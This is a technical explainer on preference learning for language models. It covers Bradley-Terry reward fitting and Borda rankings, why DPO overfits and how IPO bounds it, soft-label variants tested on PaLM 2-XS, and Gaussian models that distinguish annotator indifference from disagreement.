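If winning responses are drawn from one distribution, p₊, and losing responses are drawn independently from another, p₋, the odds that one response beats another are a ratio of two quantities that each depend on one response. The Bradley-Terry score is therefore r(y) = log( p₊(y) / p₋(y) ). For example, suppose a strong model writes A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a weak model writes them with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. If a developer always labels the strong model's response as the winner,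 A beats B in 71% of their comparisons and beats C in 86%, as scores of 0.92, 0 and −0.92 predict. Synthetic datasets that pair a stronger generator with a weaker one have this structure. Their scores measure how much more typical a response is of the stronger generator, which need not match what people would prefer.

In ordinary annotation, a person sees both responses before choosing the winner, so winners and losers are usually dependent, even if the person's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model perfectly. Pukdee and colleagues prove only a limited converse, that any probabilities of Bradley-Terry form could have come from some dataset with independent winners and losers. They suggest treating strong dependence, such as when annotators create the winner by editing the loser, as a warning sign that additivity may fail, though dependent data can still satisfy it.

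### Why the ranking follows average win rates

The weights in the projection have a simple effect on the ranking when both responses in every comparison come independently from the same distribution d. At the best fit, a small change to r(y) leaves the loss unchanged. Setting that derivative to zero gives, for every response y,

average over z of σ( r(y) − r(z) ) = average over z of P(y ≻ z)

where z is an opponent drawn from d. The left side is the win rate that the scores predict for y, and the right side is its actual win rate. Munos and colleagues prove this equality in an appendix, and Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace it back to Zermelo. The right side is the Borda score of y, after the 18th-century voting rule of Jean-Charles de Borda. The left side rises whenever r(y) rises, so a higher score always means a higher Borda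 score. If all responses appear equally often, the fitted model therefore ranks them by their average chance of winning against the others. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that version for reward models, assuming unlimited data and a free choice of score for each response.

Given which responses were compared and how often, the fit depends only on each response's total number of wins. Hamilton and colleagues illustrate this with a loop in which A beat B, B beat C and C beat A. Reversing all three results leaves each response with the same number of wins, so the fitted scores don't change. They also argue in the model's favour that, of all probability tables that predict the observed win totals, the Bradley-Terry table has the highest entropy, which roughly means that it adds the fewest assumptions to those totals.

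The link between Bradley-Terry scores and raw win rates depends on responses facing the same mix of opponents. If developers match strong responses mainly with other strong ones, the fitted model still reproduces each response's win total, but it scores a response with hard opponents higher than one with the same win rate against easier opponents.

### A response that beats both others and ranks second

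Ranking by Borda score can put a response first even though a majority prefers another one to it. Suppose A beats B and C at 0.55 each, and B beats C at 0.95. A hundred people could produce these figures as follows:

- 50 people rank A first, then B, then C.
- 5 people rank A first, then C, then B.
- 45 people rank B first, then C, then A.

A is the Condorcet winner, the response that a majority prefers to each of the others. Its Borda score, the average of its win rates against the other two, is 0.55. B beats A 45% of the time and C 95% of the time, so its Borda score is 0.70. C's is 0.25. If every pair is sampled equally often, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores are 0.44 for B, 0 for A and −0.89 for C. The model ranks B first and predicts that A beats B 39% of the time, although the true rate is 55%.

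The example belongs to a family that *On the Limitations of Elo* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) uses to show where Elo ratings, which are Bradley-Terry scores on a different scale, go wrong. In this family, A beats both B and C with probability γ, and B beats C with probability δ. The paper maps the failures numerically. Their boundary follows from the Borda scores, which put B above A when δ exceeds 3γ − 1. With γ = 0.55, this happens for any δ above 0.65.

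There is a case for putting B first, since all but five people rank it first or second, while 45 people rank A last. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda rule as favouring broadly acceptable responses over those with narrower majority support, and note that it is commonly criticised for rewarding blandness. By contrast, the equilibrium policy in the preference game that Munos and colleagues propose would always produce A.

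Annotators can also exploit the rule, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out for preference learning in general. If 31 of the 50 people who rank A, B, C claimed to prefer C to B, B's reported probability against C would fall to 0.64 and A, their first choice, would take first place.

Halpern and colleagues note that replacing each probability with its majority winner before fitting leads to the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many head-to-head majorities they win. A wins two, so it would come first instead of B. With only three votes per pair, however, majority labels would on average turn A's 0.55 into 0.575 and B's 0.95 into 0.993, and B would stay first. A would lead only with about twenty votes per pair, far more than preference datasets usually have.

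### The ranking depends on which responses people compare

B owes its first place to its large wins over C, so the result depends on how often C appears. Let C make up a share c of the sampled responses, with A and B splitting the rest equally. A's Borda score then exceeds B's by 0.05 − 0.45c, counting a response as even with itself. A leads if c is below one ninth. The fitted probabilities are:

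| Share of C among sampled responses | A over B | A over C | B over C | Ranked first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.74 | A |
| 11.1% (one ninth) | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 | A and B tie |
| 33.3% | 0.39 | 0.71 | 0.79 | B |
| 60% | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.85 | B |
| True probabilities | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.95 | |

Everyone's preferences are the same in every row. Under Luce's axiom, C should not affect the choice between A and B, but when the model is wrong, the frequency of C decides that choice. Policy training then magnifies the difference. If the reference policy produces A and B equally often and β is 0.05, the optimal policy produces B about 7,000 times as often as A when C has a one-third share, but produces A about nine times as often as B when C has a 5% share.

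This kind of shift is likely in practice because comparison data usually come from a language model's own responses. If C is a poor answer, an early model may produce it often and a later model rarely. A reward model refitted to the later model's responses could then reverse its ranking of A and B. Munos and colleagues prove more generally that whenever a Bradley-Terry fit gets some pair wrong, another sampling distribution over the same responses would give different fitted probabilities.

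Paraphrases can have the same effect. Halpern and colleagues observe that a language model may express one answer in many slightly different ways, and that the number of versions in a dataset is often arbitrary. If answers A, B and C are sampled equally often, B comes first. With five interchangeable wordings of A, five of B and one of C, C's share falls to one eleventh and A comes first. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, show that standard reward fitting is not robust to such near-duplicates, and propose weighting each response based on its similarity to the others. This makes the scores stable but doesn't settle which ranking is right, since giving all three answers equal total weight would put B first again.

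Pukdee and colleagues trained the same kind of reward model on 10,000 pairs from each of four real preference datasets and tested all four models on comparisons from one of the datasets, UltraFeedback. Accuracy ranged from 74.0% for the model trained on HH-RLHF, which has many safety-related comparisons, to 82.2% for the one trained on UltraFeedback itself. They attribute part of the gap to how well each dataset covers the differences between responses that matter in the test. But the datasets also differ in their prompts and labelling, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of sampling.

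### Whether a general preference model avoids the problem

Munos and colleagues argue that a general preference model largely avoids this dependence. Its loss is also a weighted sum of KL terms, but the model can bring each term to zero separately. With unlimited data and enough flexibility, it therefore predicts 0.55 for A against B in every row of the table, as long as the data includes that pair. Munos and colleagues also expect that developers who alternate between collecting data and training the policy would have to relearn a reward model each round, but could keep a preference model and add the new comparisons to it.

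With limited data or an imperfect model, the predictions can still depend on sampling, because accuracy for any pair depends on how much data there is near it. Suppose C has a 5% share and people make 1,000 comparisons between different responses. Only about 87 of them compare A with C. An estimate from those 87 alone has a standard error of 0.05, so C has roughly a one-in-six chance of appearing to beat A. This error shrinks with more comparisons, unlike the Bradley-Terry error.

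The single-score model may still be the better choice when data are sparse. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (2025) compares rating algorithms on simulated players whose results don't fit the Elo model. Elo ranked pairs of players well in most settings with few games per player, and more complex models could do better only as the number of games grew. Language-model data are even sparser, often with only one label per pair.

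## Training a policy directly on soft labels

When y₁ wins a comparison with y₂, DPO's loss is −log σ(Δ), where Δ is the gap between the policy's implied scores for the two responses. This gap is β times the difference between their log-ratios, log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ). This loss only handles hard labels. To train on soft labels, researchers have to change the loss, and how they change it determines how far each pair moves the policy.

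### What DPO does with a certain win

With a hard label, DPO's loss has no minimum. It falls from 0.69 at Δ = 0 to 0.13 at Δ = 2 and 0.02 at Δ = 4, and it keeps falling as Δ grows. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows that this can make the KL penalty ineffective. In DPO the penalty acts only through β. To reach a given Δ, the log-ratios of the two responses must differ by Δ/β, so a larger β normally keeps the policy closer to the reference policy. But if y₁ always wins, the best Δ is infinite and so is Δ/β, which means the optimal policy never produces y₂, however large β is.

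This can happen even when the underlying preference is uncertain. If 80% of people prefer y₁, there is a 51% chance that three labellers will all pick it, and with only one labeller the labels are always unanimous. A language model shares its parameters across prompts, so conflicting labels on similar pairs limit the gap somewhat, and developers can also stop training early. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues still expect overfitting to be a substantial problem for language models, because the number of possible responses is so large.

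RLHF should have less of this problem than DPO, even though its reward model is trained with the same loss. The ideal score for a response that always wins is still infinite, but developers usually regularise the reward model, which keeps its actual scores finite and moderate. The KL penalty then works as intended when the policy is trained to maximise those scores. DPO has no separate reward model to regularise.

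Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues demonstrate the problem with three responses and no language model. In their dataset, a beat b, b beat c, and a beat c, once each. DPO ended up always producing a at every penalty strength they tried. DPO also pushes the probability of a response that has only lost toward zero, because the loss keeps falling as that probability shrinks. Such responses are common in real data, where many responses appear only once.

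### A bounded function of the preference probability

Their remedy starts from a more general objective. Let μ be the policy that wrote the responses in the dataset, and let Ψ be any function that never decreases as the preference probability rises. The trained policy π should then

maximise  E[ Ψ( P(y ≻ y') ) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref ),  with y drawn from π and y' from μ

The opponent μ stays fixed, although Ψ can also serve as the payoff in a game where the opponent adapts. If g(y) is the average of Ψ(P(y ≻ y')) over responses y' sampled from μ, the objective is the RLHF objective with g(y) in place of the reward. The best policy is therefore the reference policy reweighted by exp(g(y)/β).

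Now let Ψ be the log-odds. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, g(y) is r(y) minus the average reward of the opponents. That average is the same for every response, so the optimal policy is the same as for RLHF and DPO.

The equivalence depends on the Bradley-Terry model being right. Suppose response A beats one opponent 99% of the time and another 30% of the time, while response B beats each of them 70% of the time and beats A half the time. A has the higher average log-odds, because the log-odds of a 99% win rate are so large. B has the higher average win rate, and if all pairs are equally common, a Bradley-Terry fit ranks B first.

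Log-odds change very rapidly near certainty. Raising a preference probability from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 0.41 to the log-odds, while raising it from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 2.31. At a probability of 1, the log-odds are infinite and the KL penalty fails.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues therefore suggest the simplest bounded choice, Ψ(p) = p, and call the method identity preference optimisation, or IPO. The reward g(y) is then the average probability that y beats a response drawn from μ, known as the Borda score of y. Because this score lies between 0 and 1, training can multiply the odds between two responses by at most e^(1/β). When the responses in each comparison are drawn independently from μ, a Bradley-Terry fit also ranks them by Borda score. With exact optimisation, IPO therefore changes how far the policy moves but keeps the same reward ranking as the Bradley-Terry fit.

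For example, if the reference policy and μ each produce y₁ half the time and y₂ half the time, and y₁ always beats y₂, then y₁ has a Borda score of 0.75 (it counts as even against itself) and y₂ has one of 0.25. The best IPO policy produces y₁ with probability σ(0.5/β), which is 51% for β = 10, 62% for β = 1 and 99.3% for β = 0.1. The best DPO policy produces y₁ 100% of the time for all three values of β.

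To turn this into a training loss, write u = Δ/β for the gap between the log-ratios. The optimal policy satisfies

u(y, y') = ( P(y ≻ μ) − P(y' ≻ μ) ) / β

where P(y ≻ μ) is the Borda score of y. A squared loss could train u towards the right-hand side, but nobody knows the Borda scores, only who won each comparison. The derivation gets around this in two steps:

1. Replace the difference in Borda scores by a label I, which is 1 if y won and 0 if it lost. For any single pair this gives a different target, but the loss over the whole dataset changes only by a constant. The reason is that u is a term for y minus the same term for y', so only each response's average label matters, and that average is its Borda score.
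2. Enter every record in both orders. A win for y₁ contributes (u − 1/β)² in one order and u² in the other, and their average equals (u − 1/(2β))² plus a constant.

The IPO loss on a winner-and-loser pair is therefore (u − 1/(2β))², so the target for u is 1/(2β), which is finite and shrinks as β grows. In terms of Δ, the target is always 1/2, which would mean a 62% preference under the Bradley-Terry model.

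Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested IPO only on small examples like these. In the largest, with four responses, IPO at β = 0.1 favoured a response that beats each of the others 75% of the time. DPO favoured one that beats one of the others 99% of the time and loses to the other two. If all pairs are equally common, the loss can't explain this difference, because the exact DPO optimum also ranks responses by average win rate, which is 0.69 for the first response and 0.50 for the second. The sampling or the optimisation must have contributed.

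IPO doesn't assume that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, but it still gives each response one number, its log-ratio to the reference policy, so it can't represent a preference loop either.

### Losses for soft labels

Conservative DPO applies the soft-label loss for reward models, −p̂ log σ(Δ) − (1 − p̂) log σ(−Δ), to the policy's Δ. With y₁ as the favoured response, p̂ is at least 0.5. The loss is lowest at Δ = log(p̂ / (1 − p̂)), which is finite whenever p̂ is below 1. Eric Mitchell proposed this loss in 2023 for datasets where a fixed share of the labels is wrong. He used the same p̂ for every pair, which is label smoothing and does not distinguish close pairs from clear ones. The formula also accepts a separate p̂ for each pair.

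For IPO, the soft-label version moves the target:

loss = ( u − (2p̂ − 1)/(2β) )²

Training IPO on individual votes has the same effect on average. If a share p̂ of the votes favours y₁, the hard-label losses average p̂(u − 1/(2β))² + (1 − p̂)(u + 1/(2β))², which equals the loss above plus a constant. Conservative DPO has the same property, which is a case of the equality between single votes and vote shares that Gheibi and Ghazizadeh prove for cross-entropy.

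Geometric DPO lacks this property. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* introduces it by replacing the winner's probability π(y₁) with the weighted geometric average π(y₁)^p̂ · π(y₂)^(1−p̂), and the loser's with π(y₁)^(1−p̂) · π(y₂)^p̂. (The averages should be normalised, but the method treats the normalising terms as constants and ignores them.) In the ratio of the two, each response has the exponent p̂ − (1 − p̂) = 2p̂ − 1, up to sign, so the loss becomes

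loss = −log σ( (2p̂ − 1) Δ )

With p̂ = 1 this is ordinary DPO. With p̂ = 0.5 the loss is constant and the pair has no effect. (The abbreviation GDPO is ambiguous, since *No Preference Left Behind* (2024) uses it for a different method, group distributional preference optimisation.)

The losses are easiest to compare by their gradients. Each gradient has the form −β · w · ( ∇log π(y₁) − ∇log π(y₂) ), where a positive weight w raises the probability of y₁ relative to that of y₂ and a negative one lowers it. The table gives the weight at the start of training, when Δ = 0, and after Δ has grown to 1.

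| Loss | Weight w | p̂ = 0.95, Δ = 0 | p̂ = 0.95, Δ = 1 | p̂ = 0.55, Δ = 0 | p̂ = 0.55, Δ = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | 1 − σ(Δ) | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| Conservative DPO | p̂ − σ(Δ) | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.05 | −0.18 |
| Geometric DPO | (2p̂ − 1)(1 − σ((2p̂ − 1)Δ)) | 0.45 | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| IPO, soft labels | 2p̂ − 1 − 2Δ | 0.90 | −1.10 | 0.10 | −1.90 |

(The IPO row is for the loss times β², which has the same minimum.)

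DPO gives both pairs the same weight, although one is nearly unanimous and the other nearly even. Conservative and geometric DPO start with the same weight, p̂ − 0.5, and differ only once the gap has grown. For the 0.55 pair, conservative DPO starts narrowing the gap when Δ passes 0.20, while geometric DPO keeps widening it at about its initial slow rate. Geometric DPO has no finite target for any p̂ above 0.5, so it slows the overfitting that Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues describe without removing the cause.

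A finite target can still be very far from the reference policy. With β = 0.1 and p̂ = 0.95, the target for conservative DPO is to multiply the reference policy's odds of y₁ over y₂ by 19¹⁰, or about six trillion. The factor for soft-label IPO is 90. With p̂ = 0.55, the factors are 7.4 for conservative DPO and 1.6 for soft-label IPO.

At p̂ = 0.5, conservative DPO pulls Δ to zero, which restores the ratio of the two responses' probabilities to its value under the reference policy. The KL-penalised objective prescribes the same ratio for two equally good responses. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* is therefore not quite accurate when it objects that conservative DPO makes unnecessary updates near p̂ = 0.5 by forcing the two responses to be equally likely.

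Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, keep the conservative loss but allow for errors in the soft label. Before each update, they replace p̂ with the value within √(ρ p̂(1 − p̂)) of it that makes the current loss largest, where the developer sets ρ. With ρ = 0.1, a label of 0.95 can move by 0.07 and a label of 0.55 by 0.16. The 0.55 becomes 0.39 if Δ is above zero and 0.71 if Δ is below zero, so in both cases the update brings Δ closer to zero. Labels close enough to 0.5 are therefore treated as ties. A hard label can't move because p̂(1 − p̂) is zero, so with hard labels the method is the same as plain DPO. Kim and colleagues report that it performs better than DPO when they corrupt the training labels.

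### The experiments on PaLM 2-XS

*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* compared these losses in 2024 on PaLM 2-XS, a small Google model now several generations old. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, holding two kinds of conversation (helpful and harmless), and listing the steps of an everyday activity, such as going to see a film (Plasma Plan).

A larger model, PaLM 2-L, supplied the soft labels through its token probabilities. On the standard datasets most of these labels were above 0.95, which leaves little to distinguish them from hard labels. The researchers therefore paired the winning responses with new ones from PaLM 2-L, and this produced many labels between 0.7 and 0.9. DPO and IPO trained on hard labels made by rounding the same probabilities, so every method learned from the same judge. PaLM 2-L then compared each trained policy's answers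 with GPT-4's. The win rates were:

| Task | Supervised baseline | DPO | Conservative DPO | Geometric DPO | IPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plasma Plan | 24.5% | 66.2% | 35.7% | 72.4% | 31.5% |
| Harmless conversation | 31.5% | 41.0% | 39.5% | 43.3% | 43.4% |
| Helpful conversation | 5.7% | 16.2% | 16.1% | 19.8% | 21.7% |
| Reddit summaries | 3.8% | 4.0% | 3.8% | 4.7% | 5.0% |

Geometric DPO did better than DPO on every task, though its lead on summarization was only 0.7 percentage points. Conservative DPO failed badly on Plasma Plan but was within 1.5 points of DPO on the other tasks.

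Even on Plasma Plan, the size of the gap depends on the measure. The win rate counts an answer as a full win whenever the judge gives it a probability of at least 0.5. The judge's average probability, which the paper also reports, was 54.3% for DPO, 45.5% for conservative DPO and 55.9% for geometric DPO. By that measure, conservative DPO trailed DPO by 9 points instead of 31, and geometric DPO's advantage over DPO shrank from 6 points to under 2. The judge evidently rated many of the plans close to GPT-4's, so small shifts in probability turned many losses into wins.

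IPO's results support neither side of the argument about overfitting. It beat DPO on the three standard tasks but lost by 35 points on Plasma Plan. On a version of Plasma Plan without the most confident labels, it scored 24.9%, almost the same as the supervised baseline, so the policy may have barely changed from its starting point. Changing IPO's target to (2p̂ − 1)/(2β) lowered its win rate slightly on the full Plasma Plan data and raised it slightly on harmless conversation.

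In a sweep of β from 0.1 to 0.5 on Plasma Plan, DPO did best at 0.1 and geometric DPO at 0.3. Geometric DPO multiplies Δ by 2p̂ − 1, which effectively lowers β. A larger β compensates for this on confident pairs, while near-ties still count for little.

### Whether a better fit makes worse text

Conservative DPO wrote poor plans but predicted the judge's preferences best of the three methods. The researchers checked which response each trained policy's implied probability, σ(Δ), favoured. All three methods did well on pairs like those in training. DPO's accuracy fell from 94.0% to 61.6% on plans from GPT-4 and 66.3% on plans from GPT-3.5, while conservative DPO had the highest accuracy on average.

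*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* calls this an objective mismatch. Preference modelling fits a whole distribution, but the policies in these tests generated text by always taking the most likely next token, which aims at the distribution's peak. If that peak is among poor responses, an accurate fit leaves it there. The paper demonstrates this with a toy problem that has 100 possible actions, a reward that varies linearly across them, and training data with two peaks, one of them where rewards are low. Conservative DPO recovered the true preferences, but its policy kept its highest peak in the low-reward region. DPO and geometric DPO exaggerated the differences in reward, which moved probability to better actions.

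But the toy policy multiplies the data distribution by e^(r(y)), which amounts to fixing β at 1. A smaller β would also have moved the peak, without distorting the preferences. Suppose the reference policy produces A four times as often as B, and people prefer B with probability 0.7. The best policy has odds for B over A of (1/4) · (7/3)^(1/β). At β = 1 these are 0.58, so A remains the most likely response. At β = 0.5 they are 1.36, so B becomes the most likely response, with the preference estimate still at 0.7. The toy problem shows that the penalty was too strong for someone who only wants the single most likely answer.

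The explanation is also incomplete for the language-model results. At β = 0.1 and p̂ = 0.8, the exact optimum of conservative DPO already multiplies the odds of the better response by 4¹⁰, or about a million. Two long responses can differ by more than that under the reference policy, so the most likely response might still not change in some cases. It is just as possible that training never got near this optimum, or that probability gaps on the training pairs poorly predict what the policy writes. The paper argues that open-ended tasks benefit from lowering the probability of both winners and losers, because the policy then tries responses outside the training data. If so, the push that Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues regard as overfitting was part of what made DPO's plans better. The reported sweep of β covers only DPO and geometric DPO, so it doesn't show whether conservative DPO would have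 done better at another setting.

The result is harder to interpret because PaLM 2-L both labelled the training pairs and judged the trained policies. It also wrote one response in each Plasma Plan training pair and the examples for supervised fine-tuning. Conservative DPO stops when the policy's implied preference matches the probability PaLM 2-L gave. DPO and geometric DPO continue past that point, towards responses that PaLM 2-L rates higher. With PaLM 2-L as the judge, this further shift will look like an improvement whether or not people would agree. The same judge graded the hard-label and soft-label methods, so this doesn't by itself explain the difference between DPO and geometric DPO, but it does weaken the claim that a better fit to preferences produces worse text. The paper notes that AI ratings generally correlate well with human ones and leaves training on human votes to future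 work.

### Tests on newer models

Later experiments agree with the 2024 result that giving every pair the same softened label tends not to help. Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, trained two Qwen2.5 models and Phi-2 on the UltraFeedback dataset and compared each method's responses with those of plain DPO. Conservative DPO with constant smoothing won less than half the time in 18 of 21 combinations of model and benchmark. Its win rate averaged 46%, so it was slightly worse than DPO, but the drop was far smaller than the collapse on Plasma Plan.

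Label smoothing can help when the labels are poor. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) labeled preference data with a probe on a model's internal activations, and DPO overfitted to the probe's mistakes. Smoothing made a Qwen3 model trained on the probe's labels more competitive with one trained on the original labels. The model has only 0.6 billion parameters and often produced degenerate text with either set of labels, so the result may not carry over to larger models.

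*Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) gives each pair its own soft label by mixing the hard label with a probability from a teacher preference model. A parameter α sets the mixture, and every setting that used the teacher's probabilities beat α = 1, which is ordinary DPO. The method also beat conservative DPO with constant smoothing and rDPO, a loss that corrects for a known rate of flipped labels, so the gain probably came from information about which pairs were close. Probabilities from a separately trained preference model worked better than those implied by a policy. The improvement over ordinary DPO conflicts with the 2024 ranking, in which training towards per-pair probabilities was worse than using hard labels. However, the mixture keeps some weight on the hard label, and the controlled experiments assume that true preferences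 follow the Bradley-Terry model.

Geometric DPO's other idea, giving near-ties little weight, has some indirect support. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) divided UltraFeedback into three groups by the gap between an AI judge's ratings of the two responses, then trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each group. Training on pairs with closer ratings was slower, separated the responses less, and produced a worse policy. One suspected cause is that DPO can lower the probability of both responses when they are very similar.

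Pang and colleagues still made use of close pairs. They applied DPO to the clearer pairs, then ran ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the higher-rated response in each of the 7,387 pairs whose ratings differed by less than 0.5. This did better than DPO alone on three benchmarks with AI judges. Geometric DPO would nearly ignore those close pairs, even though both answers are often good. The experiment shows that DPO handles close pairs badly, but it doesn't test the geometric loss because it used only hard labels.

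Cho and colleagues' own method estimates from the policy's current Δ whether each label is correct, reversed or uninformative. For uninformative pairs (ties), it pulls Δ back to zero, much as conservative DPO does at p̂ = 0.5. Across 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, it won 60.5% of comparisons with DPO on average. So pulling ties back towards the reference policy doesn't have to ruin the text, though the method also changes several other things.

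Another approach gives the loss the size of the difference between two responses directly. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (Viano, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) adds the gap between the responses' ratings to each record. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a correctly scaled rating gap is the log-odds of the soft label. Adding it could reduce the number of comparisons needed, which grows exponentially with the range of the rewards in the standard guarantee for DPO. If one response wins 99.9% of the time, almost every label is the same and contains very little information about how much better that response is. The paper shows that a reasonably accurate rating gap removes the exponential term.

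Viano and colleagues tried two main versions on Llama-3.1-8B, Zephyr-7B and Mistral-7B. One adds a squared penalty to DPO's loss on the difference between Δ and the rating gap, which gives Δ a finite target. The other subtracts a multiple of the rating gap from Δ inside the sigmoid, so the loss still keeps falling as Δ grows. Both beat DPO and IPO on average across two benchmarks, and the second version scored highest. Using graded ratings seems to have mattered more here than stopping Δ from growing.

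Almost all of these labels come from AI judges or reward models. When researchers have several human votes per pair, they have mostly used the vote shares to train reward models, as Fang and colleagues did. The closest test on a policy is in *RE-PO* (2025), which trained on MultiPref, a dataset labeled by 227 annotators. The method estimates how reliable each annotator is and uses the estimate to decide how much weight to give each recorded label and how much to give its reverse. Compared with plain DPO, it raised the win rate on AlpacaEval, an automatic benchmark, from 39.3% to 44.4% for Llama-3-8B and from 26.4% to 28.8% for Mistral-7B. The gains were similar after adjusting for response length.

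Those weights differ from the share of people who prefer a response because an annotator who often disagrees with the rest gets a low reliability, whether from carelessness or different tastes. The gains may also depend on knowing who gave each label. In Cho and colleagues' comparison on UltraFeedback, where all the labels effectively come from one source, the same method did worse than DPO in 10 of 21 cases. Nobody appears to have published the comparison that would settle the 2024 result, which would train DPO, conservative DPO and geometric DPO on human vote shares and have other people judge the text.

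## Telling indifference from disagreement

A preference probability of 0.5 between summaries A and B can mean that readers don't care which one they get and choose more or less at random, or that half strongly prefer A and half strongly prefer B. If readers are indifferent, either summary will do, but if they disagree, the policy will disappoint half of them whichever one it produces.

A Bradley-Terry reward model cannot distinguish people who are all indifferent between two responses from people who are evenly split. Its loss depends on their opinions only through the preference probability, so in both cases the loss is lowest when the two responses have equal scores. Vote shares don't help, since they are 0.5 in both cases, and a general preference model would also predict 0.5. Fang and colleagues point out that a Bradley-Terry model can represent disagreement only by shrinking the gap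 between two scores, which is also how it represents similar quality.

Other probabilities don't show how strong people's preferences are either. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot trained on its customers' comparisons. Most customers have high incomes and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose that mentioning the grant lowers utility by 1 unit for each of 80% of customers and raises it by 10 units for each of the other 20%. Average utility then rises by 1.2. If the 20% gained only 1 unit each, the average would fall by 0.6. In both cases 20% of customers prefer the answer that mentions the grant, so the comparisons look the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from such data, however many comparisons it has. *Direct Alignment with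 Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to people who choose with some randomness.

### Three explanations for an even split

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, work out exactly what anonymous votes leave open. They count a vote for B as +1, a vote for A as −1 and "neither" as 0, and describe each pair by three numbers:

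- μ is the average answer over the whole population. If people must choose, B wins with probability (1 + μ)/2.
- τ is the variance between people's own average answers, so it measures lasting disagreement.
- α is the share of answers that would be "neither" if the form allowed it.

Three very different populations all produce an even split:

| Population | Two people disagree | One person gives two different answers | Would answer "neither" |
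| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone's preference varies at random | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Half always want A, half always want B | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Everyone is indifferent and tosses a coin if forced to choose | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Anonymous forced choices give only the first column of percentages. At μ = 0, any mixture with τ + α ≤ 1 fits those percentages equally well. Asking the same people twice identifies τ, because the rate at which two people disagree minus the rate at which one person changes her answer equals τ/2. Offering a "neither" option identifies α. Finding all three numbers requires both the repeated questions and the "neither" option. The repeats must be independent, because a person who remembers her first answer will look more consistent than she is.

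In simulations, Saravanan and colleagues gave each pair 512 ordinary votes, plus up to 64 repeated judgements and 64 answers with a "neither" option. Only the combination of all three reliably distinguished pairs with noise to average out, pairs with disagreement to preserve, and pairs whose questions should be asked again. Preference datasets have far fewer answers per pair.

### A mean and a variance for each response

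Siththaranjan and colleagues introduced distributional preference learning, in which the reward model gives each response a distribution of scores instead of a single score. The spread is meant to capture what they call hidden context, which is anything the model doesn't see that affects a judgement, such as who the annotator is. Unlike uncertainty from having too little data, this spread remains even with unlimited comparisons.

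The simplest version is Thurstone's model with a separate amount of noise for each response. The utility of response A follows a normal distribution with mean m_A and standard deviation s_A, independently of the other responses. If Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, then

P(A ≻ B) = Φ( (m_A − m_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²) )

If A's mean is 1 higher than B's, A wins 92% of the time when both standard deviations are 0.5 and 64% when both are 2. If the means are equal, A wins 50% of the time whatever the standard deviations are, so evidence about the spread has to come from comparisons with other summaries. Suppose a third summary, C, has a mean 1 below A's and a standard deviation of 0.5. A beats C 92% of the time if A's standard deviation is 0.5, but only 69% if it is 2. Narrow distributions for both A and B would suggest that people are indifferent between them,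 while wide ones would suggest that people disagree.

But comparisons alone do not determine the scale. Doubling every mean and every standard deviation doubles the top and bottom of the fraction, so a mean gap of 2 with standard deviations of 1 again gives 92%. Adding a constant to every mean also leaves the probabilities unchanged. Fang and colleagues prove both points. The Bradley-Terry model fixes the amount of noise in advance, so only the constant remains undetermined.

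The problem is worse when each comparison involves two responses to the same prompt, because the constant and the multiplier can then differ from prompt to prompt, so comparisons can't show whether people disagree more about one prompt than another. Even within a prompt, n responses give n(n − 1)/2 probabilities for estimating 2n − 2 free parameters. Determining the relative spreads therefore requires at least four responses, and many datasets have only two per prompt.

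### Why the variance does not produce cycles

The denominator in the Gaussian formula is always positive, and Φ(z) exceeds one half exactly when z is positive. A therefore beats B more than half the time if and only if m_A > m_B, and the variances affect only the size of the majority. The Gaussian model can't represent majorities that prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, because the means would have to satisfy m_A > m_B > m_C > m_A, which is impossible.

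Gaussian models allow more varied probabilities than Bradley-Terry. If A beats B and B beats C with probability 0.7 each, Bradley-Terry requires 0.845 for A against C, while a Gaussian model can produce any value strictly between 0.7 and 1. The probability stays above 0.7 because the gap between the mean scores of A and C is proportional to √(s_A² + s_B²) + √(s_B² + s_C²), where s is the standard deviation of each score, and this sum is always greater than √(s_A² + s_C²), the standard deviation of the difference between the two scores.

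This flexibility can change which response comes first. In the earlier example, A beat B and C with probability 0.55 each, B beat C with probability 0.95, and Bradley-Terry ranked B first. A Gaussian model that gives A a standard deviation 100 times that of B and C can produce 0.55 for A over B, 0.56 for A over C and 0.95 for B over C. This model ranks A first and identifies it as the divisive response, which fits a population where 55% of people rank A first and 45% rank it last.

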